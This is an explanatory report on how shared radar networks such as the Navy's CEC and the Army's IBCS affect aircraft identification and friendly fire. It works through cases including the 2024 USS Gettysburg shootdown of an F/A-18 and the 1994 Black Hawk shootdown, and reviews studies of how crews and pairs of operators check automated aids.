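Sharing IFF replies is the most direct way composite tracking improves identification. CEC treats a transponder's reply as another measurement and adds it to the composite track. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of friendly aircraft have a dead transponder, and that the airframe blocks 10% of the other aircraft's replies to any one ship. A ship working alone would get no reply from 14.5% of friendly aircraft, while three ships pooling their replies would miss only 5.1%, if the blockages are independent. Adding more ships cannot bring the figure below 5%, because dead transponders never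 reply. The benefit also depends on matching replies to the right composite track, which did not reliably happen aboard USS Gettysburg in December 2024.

Sharing measurements also helps prevent double counting, because a computer can identify which radar made each measurement and count it only once. This protection ends when ships pass composite tracks outside the network over Link 11 or Link 16, because the tracks become ordinary finished tracks and receivers can no longer separate the measurements behind them.

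### Which errors everyone then shares

One ship in the network acts as the net control unit, and its operator can enter identity rules that every other unit then applies. The rules use an aircraft's speed, its position relative to borders and airways, and its IFF replies. Suppose the operator enters a rule that labels any fast aircraft outside the airways as assumed hostile if it does not answer IFF. If a friendly jet with a dead transponder and little fuel then takes a shortcut home outside the airways, five ships applying the rule would each label it assumed hostile at the same moment, without copying the label from one another.

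Ships that apply identical rules to identical data will identify an aircraft the same way, so a captain who asks the other four ships what they see will hear the same answer four times. Because their agreement has a common cause, it does not confirm that the identification is correct. When two ships disagree about an aircraft, the disagreement is a warning that one of them is wrong, and identical rules and data remove that warning. Shared rules do fix the problem of differing automatic rules, which were among the "deadly sins" that the joint program's engineers wanted to eliminate.

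A fault in the most accurate radar is another danger, because the computer gives that radar's data the most weight. If the 100-meter radar in the earlier example has an undetected offset of 1,000 meters, the composite track shifts by 800 meters on every display, while the computer still calculates an expected error of 89 meters. Gridlock should catch an offset this large by comparing the radars, but every unit depends on it to do so.

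False tracks spread in the same way. The Johns Hopkins engineers found that a false-track rate one ship could tolerate was often too high for a network, and they added processing to remove the false tracks. If 20 ships each produced and shared one false track an hour, every crew would see a new one every three minutes on average.

### How the Army joined its radars and launchers

In 2003, a Patriot launcher worked with its own battery's radar and control van. The Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) instead uses interface kits to connect Patriot radars, Patriot launchers and Sentinel air surveillance radars to a common fire control network. Soldiers run the battle from Engagement Operations Centers, which both battalions and batteries use. According to Breaking Defense (2020), the system combines targeting data from previously incompatible radars into one track and sends it to the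 launcher best able to take the shot.

This could have helped in both of the 2003 shootdowns, though in different ways. Other radars might have shown the crew that hit the Tornado a longer history of the jet flying like an aircraft, and the operators of those radars might have known it was friendly. But the computer would still have received no IFF reply, and if the shared software had used the same broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, it could have sent the wrong label to every center on the network.

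In the F/A-18 case, the benefit depends on which radars IBCS combines. If neighboring Patriot radars created the false missile track between them, fusing their data might have made the track seem more credible. A Sentinel radar, which has a different design, might have shown no missile there. The software would then have to treat the missing detection as evidence against the track, instead of assuming that the Sentinel had missed a small, fast target.

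### What the Navy, the Army and the manufacturer claim

Official descriptions of the two networks tend to promise a better picture and better decisions, and only imply that friendly fire will fall. *Cooperative Engagement Capability*, a Navy briefing (Alexander, 2018), lists "consistent identification" and more accurate and continuous tracks among CEC's benefits. The U.S. Navy's *CEC* (2021) describes the result as a single integrated air picture. The laboratory's 1995 article comes closest to a safety claim, predicting that an identical picture on every unit in a large allied operation would allow "a safer coordination of operations".

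Consistent identification is a weaker claim than correct identification, since crews can all agree on a wrong label.

Claims about IBCS focus more on speed. After the system's initial operational test, an executive at its manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, said it helped soldiers make "more informed and faster decisions", Defence Industry Europe reported. According to company text reprinted in Arabian Defence's *Integrated Battle Command System Intercepts Cruise Missiles in Key Test*, the system will provide more time to assess and respond to threats. In DVIDS's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense System Achieves Full Rate Production*, the Army's project manager described a "more effective and coordinated capability". Earlier detection gives crews more time, but this protects friendly aircraft only if they use it to check the track's label rather than to fire sooner.

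### Three decades of CEC trials

The 1994 trials tested whether CEC could produce the same tracks on every unit. Five ships with four types of combat system took part, along with a U.S. Customs Service aircraft that relayed data. All the units built the same composite picture off Virginia, in heavy civilian and military traffic and under severe jamming. The ships then fired missiles at drones near Puerto Rico, and the missiles came within lethal distance in almost all cases.

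These were demanding tests of tracking, but they reveal little about identification. In one firing, the rules chosen for the scenario labeled most tracks "unknown assumed friendly", and the firing ship marked the drone "unknown assumed enemy" just after the drone was launched. The laboratory reported that identities matched across the ships but gave no figure for how many were correct.

In 1994, the Navy sent the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) picture to displays at a Patriot unit, and studies began on connecting the two systems directly. The Defense Science Board identified poor exchange of tracks between Patriot and Aegis ships as one of three shortfalls in the 2003 Iraq war.

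Connecting CEC to the ships' own computers proved harder than the trials suggested. The laboratory had expected full certification in 1996 and an operational evaluation of smaller equipment in 1998. That year the Navy found that CEC and new combat system software did not work together properly aboard two cruisers, USS Hue City and USS Vicksburg, and it postponed the evaluation. Identical tracks inside the CEC processors are not enough, because each ship's combat system still has to combine them with its own tracks and display the result to the crew, who act on what they see.

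The ship version of CEC went through operational testing in fiscal 2001. According to DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, testers found in late fiscal 2004 that the aircraft version still had faults seen in the ship tests, though the Navy later fixed or reduced most of the problems found in 2004. By 2018, more than 140 ships, aircraft and Marine Corps land units had CEC, according to a note in that year's reprint of Bath's article.

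Testing of the current versions has lagged behind their use. The Navy did not evaluate the Aegis version in fiscal 2024, and DOT&E noted that the Navy had not acted on a 2020 recommendation to test the version aboard its newer radar planes. In March 2025, the cruiser USS Chosin held tracking exercises with the destroyer USS Mustin. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that these exercises revealed performance issues in both Aegis and CEC, but it does not describe the issues. Mechanical and electrical problems aboard the Chosin shortened the test. DOT&E still had too little data to judge whether CEC was effective on Aegis ships, and the Navy does not expect to finish this testing until fiscal 2028.

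### What the IBCS tests found

The most informative public results come from the first user test of IBCS, held from March to May 2016, which included three 72-hour runs, two missile flight tests and simulated battles. For most of the 72-hour runs, screens showed several false tracks while only one test aircraft was flying, and DOT&E reported that operators often struggled to pick out the targets that mattered. IBCS also produced duplicate tracks on Link 16 and had trouble with reporting responsibility. Soldiers could not coordinate effectively with the identification and engagement authorities, who are supposed to catch a battery's mistakes.

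The network was meant to give one clean picture, but at first it produced the kinds of error it was supposed to remove. DOT&E attributed much of the trouble to immature software, which also made workstations freeze. The system had a 6% chance of running for 72 hours without a failure serious enough to stop the mission, compared with the required 90%. The Army put its production decision on hold.

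A second user test ran from July to September 2020. DOT&E reported early results showing better reliability and stability, but the full report is classified. Breaking Defense's *IBCS Defeats 2 Missiles in Flight* (2020) describes the second of two live firings that August, in which soldiers shot down two target drones almost simultaneously. Officers said the hardest part of the test was a simulation in which crews faced "literally hundreds of threats". The simulation is good practice for a mass raid, but it does not test whether a crew will hold fire on a single friendly jet.

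The initial operational test ran from August 2021 to October 2022 and included three missile flight tests, a period of live air operations, and simulation. Software problems had delayed the flight tests. Northrop Grumman told Defense News that soldiers intercepted three targets in two of them, some during electronic attack (*Northrop says IBCS successful in latest flight tests*). In *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, DOT&E considered the whole test adequate to judge the system's effectiveness, but its assessment, including how well soldiers identified aircraft, is classified. In its next annual report, DOT&E left its evaluation unchanged and again recommended that the Army demonstrate corrections to the faults found.

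A smaller trial in November 2023 connected IBCS to a new radar. DOT&E's *Integrated Fires Test Campaign (IFTC)* lists one radar, one operations center and four simulated launchers, with three days of simulation and four days of live flying without enemy interference. Nobody from outside the Army's air and missile defense community took part. DOT&E judged the trial inadequate for assessing the radar's effectiveness because the simulation tools were immature.

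It also pointed out that the Army does not have enough fixed-wing aircraft to fly as live targets for tracking. This is a serious problem for measuring friendly fire, because the aircraft most at risk belong mainly to the Air Force, the Navy and allies. Older Patriot tests had the same gap. In 2017, a long test covered new Patriot software meant to improve combat identification and reduce false tracks, but every target that Patriot engaged was a missile. DOT&E then repeated its advice to try the system in joint and coalition exercises with many types of aircraft. It also still wanted a flight test against an anti-radiation missile, which is what a Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for 14 years earlier.

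The choice of soldiers may also make the results look too good. The battalion that ran a flight test on October 2, 2025 (Pierce, 2025, *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*) also operated IBCS in the 2023 trial, and Behrens had given it the job of testing the system before 2018. Individual soldiers come and go, but a unit with years of practice on IBCS is likely to spot the system's errors more often than one that has just received it.

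### IBCS in service

The Pentagon approved full-rate production in April 2023, and the Army received conditional approval to issue the equipment to a test battalion in the United States. By October 2025, production equipment was going to Europe and the Indo-Pacific, according to a Northrop Grumman release (*Integrated battle command system proves performance in flight test*, EDR Magazine, 2025). That autumn the Army was still running its follow-on operational test, in which soldiers shot down two targets imitating cruise missiles, the company reported (*Integrated battle command system intercepts cruise missiles in key test*, EDR Magazine, 2025). The Army planned further trials of the new radar in fiscal 2026, before sending it to Guam.

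Poland, the first foreign buyer of IBCS, ordered it with its Patriot batteries in 2018 and has since put the first batteries into service. Polish crews work close to the war in Ukraine, in airspace used by allied fighters, airliners and sometimes Russian drones, so their records could provide far more evidence about identification than tests with a few drones on a desert range. Besides interceptions, the records would need to show how often the system mislabeled a friendly aircraft or an airliner, and how often a soldier caught the error.

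In the United States, outsiders may find it harder to follow the evidence. POGO, a watchdog group, reported that the Pentagon, citing operational security, had removed the links to DOT&E's annual reports from its website. The reports themselves were still online in August 2026.

### Why intercepts cannot settle the question

In the 2003 war, Patriots shot down two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. If a new system made no mistakes in a trial, testers could be 95% confident that its true error rate was below about three divided by the number of sorties. They would need more than 61,000 sorties without a mistake to show that it did better than the Patriots of 2003. If only one sortie in ten in Iraq came near a Patriot, they would still need about 6,000. Even if the 2013 Mode 5 test had checked a network for mistaken shots and found none, its 272 sorties would only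 have ruled out error rates above about 1.1%.

Simulation can supply the numbers, but only for failures its designers have included. For example, a simulated radar produces ghost tracks only if someone has programmed it to. Counting wrong labels in live exercises is more promising, because wrong labels are much more common than wrong shots. The joint program's measures of identity correctness could be used for this if the exercises included enough friendly aircraft, some with their transponders off.

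The earlier shootdowns suggest that better tracking could prevent some identification errors but not others. If the airliner's old track number confused the crew of USS Vincennes, CEC's common numbering might have prevented that. Attaching IFF replies automatically would also have been safer than moving a gate by hand. But the cruiser's computer already tracked the airliner correctly, and the crew would still have had to read a more accurate track. The Patriot's track of the Tornado was also accurate enough for a missile to hit the jet, and the error was in how the jet was classified.

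If track errors cause half of all mistaken identifications and a network removes 80% of those errors, mistaken identifications would fall by 40%. That would be a large improvement, but the half and the 80% are guesses. The reduction would be smaller if most mistakes come from broad criteria, silent transponders and misread screens, as the best-documented cases suggest. It would also be smaller for aircraft from another service. Shepherd (2020), in *Army Air and Missile Defense*, argued that the services' separate systems could not pass data across the joint force, so an Army crew might have an excellent composite track of a Navy jet but not the Navy's identification of it.

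Commanders may also trade the added safety for flexibility. The 1995 article anticipated letting fighters and missiles work in the same airspace, target by target, instead of in separate zones. Suppose composite tracking halves the chance of a mistake for each friendly aircraft within missile range, but sharing airspace puts three times as many friendly aircraft there. The expected number of friendly fire incidents then rises by half, even though the network works as intended.

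## Why did USS Gettysburg fire on its own strike group's aircraft?

Early on December 22, 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman for anti-ship missiles. The jets appeared as unknown on the cruiser's displays, and the crew wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed and that the ship's identification systems were working. The cruiser shot down the lead jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and narrowly missed the other. Someone on the strike group's staff could see the tracks marked as friendly, so the cruiser's misidentification had not spread through the network, but the network did not correct it either.

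### The night of December 21

The strike group, a carrier and the ships and aircraft operating with it, had entered the Red Sea a week earlier. That night it launched its first strike on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships there. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles. Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* quotes the Navy's investigators as saying that the group spent several hours defending itself.

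The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation on December 4, 2025. The sequence below comes mainly from *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's analysis of that report, with details from Air Force Times. Times are in Zulu (universal time), three hours behind local time in the Red Sea.

| Zulu time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:49 | Fighters assigned to defend the group take off |
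| 17:11 | An E-2D radar plane takes off and starts the network that shares radar measurements |
| 18:15 | Gettysburg reports losing Link 16, and the strike aircraft launch two minutes later |
| 18:21 | The E-2D reports three possible cruise missiles 175 nautical miles away |
| 20:03 | The strike aircraft report releasing their weapons, and the E-2D tracks eight more threats |
| Just after 21:00 | Link 16 returns, and ships shoot at two incoming missiles |
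| 21:51 | The last strike aircraft has landed |
| 23:23 | Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks |
| 23:24 or 23:25 | Gettysburg fires at the lead jet |
| About 40 seconds later | Gettysburg fires at the trailing jet |
| About 23:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain has still given no order to stop |

The lead jet was a tanker that had been refueling other fighters. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) describes both jets as returning from airstrikes, but in Shukla's chronology the strike aircraft had all landed an hour and a half earlier. This may help explain the mistake, because someone who had counted the strike aircraft as they landed could easily have concluded that everyone was back, although tankers, defending fighters and the E-2D were still flying.

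When the cruiser fired, the lead jet was at 2,000 feet and 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Most anti-ship cruise missiles fly lower and faster than that near their targets, so comparing the jet's height and speed with a missile's would have given reason to doubt the missile label. The trailing jet was five miles behind at 5,000 feet. Two unidentified tracks in a line may have looked like a salvo, but the second was weak evidence that the first was a missile, because both lacked a friendly label for related reasons.

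### A new watch and an unreported fault

*U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (The Aviationist, 2025) reports that as the jets returned, the watch in the cruiser's combat information center was changing, a helicopter landing had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar, and both the ship's IFF and the E-2D's radar were malfunctioning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction.

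Shukla reports that the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven such Mode 5 IFF failures a day over the previous week. In the last five hours, the crew reset the system after five more failures and reported none of them to the strike group, whose standing orders required working IFF on every U.S. ship. Five failures in five hours is a rate of 24 a day, about twice the week's average if the log counted failures the same way. A crew that has reset a system dozens of times may come to consider the fault too routine to mention at a handover.

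The ship's network for sharing radar measurements did not make up for the loss. Operators told investigators that IFF replies failed to correlate with the composite tracks, so a display could show an aircraft's exact position without the reply that identified it.

The helicopter landing may also have caused Gettysburg to lose its identification of the jet as friendly. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that an operator on Gettysburg had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the radar coverage was reduced. When the radar detected the jet again, by his account, someone labeled it an incoming missile. An aircraft that drops off the radar can return as a new track without its old identity. It may also appear suddenly at close range, as a low-flying missile does. Eyer relied on unnamed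 sources and wrote in early 2025, before the Navy released its findings, so his account needs confirmation.

The new watch also knew little about which aircraft to expect. Gettysburg's crew had taken no part in planning the strike and had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing. Shukla notes that the slides left out the plan for the defending fighters, the zones that fighters and missiles would share, and the distances at which one would hand targets over to the other. The cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of supply ships had cut a planned group exercise from ten days to two.

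Responsibility for the air battle was also split. Gettysburg commanded the group's air and missile defense, while an officer on the carrier controlled the fighters. The people who knew best where the friendly jets were did not control the cruiser's missiles. When commanders reassigned some strike aircraft to air defense that evening, the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised and called his superiors to voice concern, Air Force Times reports. However, he did not later question the identity of the tracks.

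### Why a partly working network is dangerous

An unlabeled track can mean that an aircraft is not friendly, or that its friendly label did not arrive. The two look the same on the operator's screen. The likelihood of each depends on how well the network is working, which the screen may not show.

Suppose, with invented figures, that ten friendly aircraft approach the carrier for every missile, and that missiles never carry a friendly label.

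| State of the network | Friendly aircraft that lack a label | Chance that an unlabeled track is a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 1% | 91% |
| Partly working | 50% | 17% |
| Down | 100% | 9% |

A partly working network still provides more information than one that is down, because it correctly labels half the friendly aircraft. But the crew may read it as if it were fully working, and treat an unlabeled track as almost certainly a missile when it is probably a friend. If the network is plainly down, every aircraft is unlabeled, so a careful crew will stop drawing conclusions from missing labels.

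Intermittent faults make this mistake more likely because friendly labels reappear on some tracks after each reset, so the system seems to have recovered. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Link 16 had also dropped out repeatedly in the days and hours before the shots. The long outage had ended about two hours earlier, so the watch had some reason to think the link was back to normal.

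Link 16 should have protected the jets even without IFF, since friendly aircraft use it to report their own position and identity. Investigators listed a problem with these reports among the ship's deficiencies. Eyer offers two explanations, which an operator could not have told apart. The jet was reportedly not transmitting on Link 16, and a software fault in the cruiser sometimes held up such messages. He writes that the same part of the ship's computer also held up Mode 5 replies and reports from the operators who listen for radar signals. If he is right, a fault in that one part could disrupt three apparently separate ways of recognizing a friendly aircraft. The Navy later acknowledged faults in Aegis software, including in how it handles IFF, but that does not confirm each of the faults he describes.

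The rules can make a missing label even more dangerous. According to Eyer, when the group was under attack, ships were expected to shoot down anything not positively identified as friendly. The missile system also sends a Mode 5 challenge before every shot and blocks the launch if it receives a valid reply. If IFF fails, no valid reply arrives, so the safeguard allows every shot. Blocking all launches when IFF fails would leave the ship defenseless against real missiles.

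An easier precaution is to test the system against aircraft whose identity is certain. Gettysburg had its own helicopter nearby and an E-2D overhead. If either had failed to show as a friend, the watch would have learned that a missing friendly label was weak evidence that night that an aircraft was hostile. The display could also show how long ago the IFF last received a valid reply from any aircraft, so that an incoming watch would not have to rely on the outgoing one to report a fault.

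### Who knew that the jets were friendly

The jets' crews and the carrier's approach controllers, who were expecting the lead jet, knew the aircraft were friendly. Air Force Times reports that the strike group's lawyer saw "blue tracks", meaning friendly ones, on a display where the cruiser had reported a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Investigators concluded that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident.

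It is less clear how much people aboard the cruiser knew. The Washington Times quotes the investigators as saying that "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that the jets were friendly. Eyer gives the examples of the operator who had received the Mode 5 reply and another who recognized the jet from its radar signals. The second operator reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. Eyer also writes that a woman on the carrier announced over the air defense circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully or often enough to be heard. The investigators' finding is consistent with Eyer's details but doesn't prove them.

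The E-2D was in a good position to help, but its radar was faulty. Neither Shukla nor TWZ describes how its crew had labeled the two jets or what the group's other warships displayed. The blue tracks show that some part of the group had a correct picture, but not that every ship did.

This makes the Gettysburg case more like the Tornado shootdown of 2003 than the F/A-18 shootdown that year, in which several Patriot units agreed that the aircraft was a missile. In both the Gettysburg and Tornado cases, the unit that fired lacked an identification that others had or could have obtained. But the Patriot crew knew that their communications were poor, while the Gettysburg crew thought they were connected. Gettysburg also commanded the group's air defense, so other ships had reason to assume that it had the best picture, as the captain of USS Sides had assumed about Vincennes in 1988.

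### What "forceful backup" means

In the Navy, forceful backup means that anyone who sees a mistake developing speaks up and keeps insisting until the person in charge deals with it. A quiet remark or an unacknowledged button press is not enough. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites a lack of forceful backup "on the cruiser", too little joint training, and a lack of cohesion in the group as causes. Task & Purpose quotes a broader finding, that watchstanders throughout the strike group failed to provide forceful backup although they had trained for it.

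The group needed forceful backup because it operated under "command by negation", in which a subordinate commander acts on his own judgment, announces what he is doing, and continues unless his superior forbids it. Gettysburg announced on the radio that it was engaging track GB121 with "birds", meaning surface-to-air missiles, and silence counted as consent. To object in time, a listener had to find that track on a display and notice that it was friendly before the missile launched.

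According to Shukla, the cruiser detected the tracks at 23:23 and fired at 23:24, so anyone who first learned of the problem from the announcement had only seconds to respond. The investigators' claim that there was enough time is more convincing if it covers the preceding hours, when people could have reported the IFF failures, sent the cruiser the full air plan, or told it which aircraft were still flying.

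Investigators also concluded that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot. He or his staff would have had about 40 seconds to realize that the first shot was a mistake and get an order through. That was possible, since the lawyer had noticed the blue tracks at about that time, but they would have had to react very quickly. It is harder to defend the delay afterward, when the battle watch captain, who watched the battle on the admiral's behalf, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. The cruiser had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire. TWZ reports that other people called for a cease-fire and that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear them.

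Communication was poor even within the ship. Shukla writes that nobody warned the cruiser's helicopter, which was approaching to land, about the engagement. The flash of the first missile overwhelmed the crew's night-vision goggles, and the ship fired the second while the helicopter was still nearby.

The Navy held Hodges responsible and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", but also wrote that action at several levels could have prevented it. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, said he had failed to assess the combined risk of faulty equipment and limited practice. This account is fairer than one that blames only the captain, because Hodges depended on a team that did not know its IFF was failing. It also answers part of Eyer's earlier complaint that the Navy tends to sacrifice one captain and leave wider problems alone. But the Navy redacted the disciplinary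 measures, so outsiders cannot tell whether it held anyone else to account.

The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives alongside its software repairs. Training people to object to a mistaken shot can work only if someone has the correct information and can reach the person firing. Repairing IFF and Link 16 would put that information on the cruiser's own screens, so nobody would need to call out a warning.

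### The F-15Es over Kuwait

There is much less evidence about the three U.S. F-15Es lost over Kuwait on March 1–2, 2026. Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defenses, and press reports blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot. Both accounts may be right, because a country's air defenses can include fighters as well as missile batteries. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) cites sources who also described Kuwaiti friendly fire.

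By September, U.S. congressional researchers were listing all three jets as friendly fire losses, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026). This is evidence of friendly fire, but not of any particular cause. As of early December 2026, no published investigation had established who fired or why.

The relevant safeguards depend on who fired. A fighter pilot might have been able to look at the aircraft before firing, and a controller might have cleared the shot. A missile battery would have depended more on IFF, flight corridors and the shared picture. One pilot or crew could have made the same error three times on their own. If several units fired, they may have copied a label from one another or shared a fault such as missing IFF codes.

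Gettysburg lost friendly labels in a faulty network, but there is no public evidence that Kuwaiti operators had a failing data link or IFF. They may have had the correct identities and fired anyway. To determine which happened, investigators would need the shooter's display records, the IFF replies and the voice recordings, and Kuwait probably holds at least some of them.

Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, counts four U.S. fighters lost to apparent friendly fire in that war. The latest was an F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4. Central Command now attributes that loss to friendly fire, according to Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026). Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reports that another U.S. aircraft did the targeting, so an ally's older equipment is unlikely to explain the loss.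 But the military's phrase "incorrect targeting" could describe a wrong label, a correct label on the wrong track, or a weapon that followed a different aircraft from the one the pilot aimed at.

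## Do more people watching the same display catch more errors?

A second person catches more errors only if that person makes different mistakes from the first and keeps checking as carefully as someone working alone. Two people at the same display often make the same mistakes and check less carefully. In laboratory experiments, pairs were usually not clearly better than individuals at catching a machine's errors, though they did better when each partner expected individual feedback. In 1994, several people aboard a U.S. radar plane could have warned two fighter pilots that the helicopters ahead were friendly, but none of them did.

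### What a second opinion is worth

The hypothetical classifier described earlier caught all nine missiles of the 2003 war but mislabeled one in 1,000 of the 41,000 friendly sorties as missiles, so only 18% of its missile labels were right. Suppose an observer is equally accurate, and nobody fires unless a second, equally accurate observer agrees.

Let p be the rate at which one observer gives a false label. Let c be the fraction of those false labels whose cause also fools the second observer. In the remaining cases, the second observer makes the same mistake only by coincidence, at the usual rate p. Both are then wrong about the same sortie at this rate:

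joint false rate = cp + (1 − c)p²

| False labels with a shared cause (c) | Sorties that both mislabel | Agreed missile labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 99.5% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 95.2% |
| 10% | 4.1 | 68.5% |
| 50% | 20.5 | 30.5% |
| All | 41 | 18% |

For 99% of agreed labels to be right, no more than about one false label in 800 could have a shared cause. Adding observers of the same kind helps very little. If a tenth of false labels have a shared cause, a third observer raises the share of agreed labels that are right only from 68.5% to 68.7%. The two Patriot batteries that agreed in April 2003 that a track was a missile used the same type of radar and software, so the share of their false labels with a shared cause was probably high.

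The value of c also depends on the kind of error. Two people at one display read the screen separately, but they share the sensors, the correlation software and any labels already on the tracks. On USS Vincennes, a second person checking the altitude figure could have caught a misreading, but could not have learned from the "F-14" tag on the large display that the IFF reply behind it came from another aircraft.

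The formula also assumes that the first observer works just as carefully once the second arrives. Psychologists have tested this assumption.

### Crews with an automated aid

Earlier research found that people sometimes perform better in company, but also that they tend to make less effort when a group shares responsibility for a task, which psychologists call social loafing. *Automation*, Skitka's report on experiments for NASA, cites a 1989 study in which people spotting brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups as alone.

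Skitka first measured how an automated aid affects one person. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they responded to map points and gauges. Half had an aid that announced events, but it missed six out of 100. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Overall, though, students with the aid responded correctly to more events, about 89 compared with 84.

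Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It produces omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction.

The next experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number. If each partner had watched as well as one person alone, and their lapses had been independent, a pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six events. An improvement that large would probably have been visible with 48 pairs.

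The experiment gave the second person a limited role. Only the "pilot" could press the buttons, and the "co-pilot" had 75 multiplication problems to work on while monitoring the display. Crew members in a combat information center also have other work, so this setup is plausible, but the result does not show what a second person with no other task would catch.

Training helped more than a partner did. Students who learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 2.59 of the wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one significantly reduced these errors. No form of training reduced omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the same findings in a journal in 2000.

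NASA ran a parallel simulation with professional pilots, all of whom flew in two-person crews. The simulation could show that trained crews also make these errors, but without solo pilots for comparison, it was a poor test of how much the second pilot contributed.

### Two people checking one machine

Researchers in Berlin measured checking more directly by counting how often people opened the raw data behind a machine's diagnosis. In experiments published in 2007 and 2013, people checked less when they believed a partner was checking too, and were more likely to miss a failure. But people working alone checked nearly everything, which left little room for a pair to do better.

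*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) compared pairs with individuals on a demanding set of tasks. The 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes, ordering chemicals, exchanging coolant and monitoring a system that diagnosed the state of 144 reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, a participant had to open two readings within a few seconds. Some participants worked alone. Others had a partner at the next workstation, behind a divider, and understood that only the pair's combined performance would count. Partners could not talk to each other.

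| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One person with a partner | 85 |
| The pair, counting a check by either partner | 125 |

Pairs checked an average of 125 diagnoses and people working alone checked 112, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can largely cancel the benefit of a second person. That may be too pessimistic, because the study was small and the pairs still left fewer diagnoses unchecked on average (19 compared with 32). If both partners had checked as often as people working alone, and independently of each other, the pair would have covered about 137. On these averages, loafing removed about half of the expected benefit.

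As they gained practice, people working alone checked slightly more, while people with partners checked slightly less. Most of the pairs' advantage came in the first eight minutes. If the decline continues, it would be more worrying on a watch that lasts for hours.

The machine in this study never made a mistake, so the researchers could count checks but not failures caught. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments that did include failures. When participants expected only the team's performance to count, those with partners found 25% fewer failures than those working alone, and the two partners combined did no better than one person. If someone working alone finds 80% of failures, a 25% reduction leaves each partner finding 60%, and two such partners, if independent, would find 84% between them. Without loafing, each would still find 80%, and together they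 would find 96%.

Other pairs expected individual feedback after the experiment. Each partner checked about as much as someone working alone and found about as many failures, and together the pairs did better than one person. This is the clearest evidence that a second person can help, and it suggests that people in pairs check less because nobody will know what they personally missed.

An earlier study of airline-type cockpits, by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, partly supports this idea. Pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers' own attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so pilots who were already careful may simply have been more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also "remembered" expected cues that had not been there, as some of the Vincennes crew may have done.

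None of these experiments put participants in danger, and fear could make people more careful or less careful. The separated partners in Berlin could not influence each other's judgments. Members of a real crew talk to each other, which can correct a mistake or spread one, as the shouted altitude reports did on Vincennes.

### The Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On April 14, 1994, two F-15s shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawks that were carrying officials from several countries through the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. An AWACS radar plane was monitoring the zone from Turkish airspace. According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review for Congress of the military's investigations, the AWACS crew knew that the helicopters had flown into the area, but the fighter pilots did not. The pilots twice reported unknown contacts to the AWACS, and nobody aboard told them that friendly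 helicopters were nearby.

The AWACS began receiving IFF replies from the helicopters about seven minutes before the shootdown. The replies became more frequent for three minutes and then continued without interruption for two. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to pick out the helicopters. The crew therefore had its clearest evidence between four and two minutes before the shootdown.

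The encyclopedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident* adds that friendly helicopter symbols had reappeared on the senior director's screen, and that the zone's controller answered the pilots' second report by confirming a radar contact at that position. His answer was accurate but omitted the information the pilots most needed.

| Person | Information available | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Lead F-15 pilot | No steady IFF reply, and a look of three to four seconds | Called the helicopters Hinds and fired |
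| Wingman | A look of two to three seconds, from farther away | Did not say that he could not identify them, and fired when told to |
| Controller for aircraft in the zone | The pilots' reports and friendly IFF replies | Confirmed a contact but gave no warning |
| Senior director, who supervised the controllers | Friendly helicopter symbols | Gave no warning |
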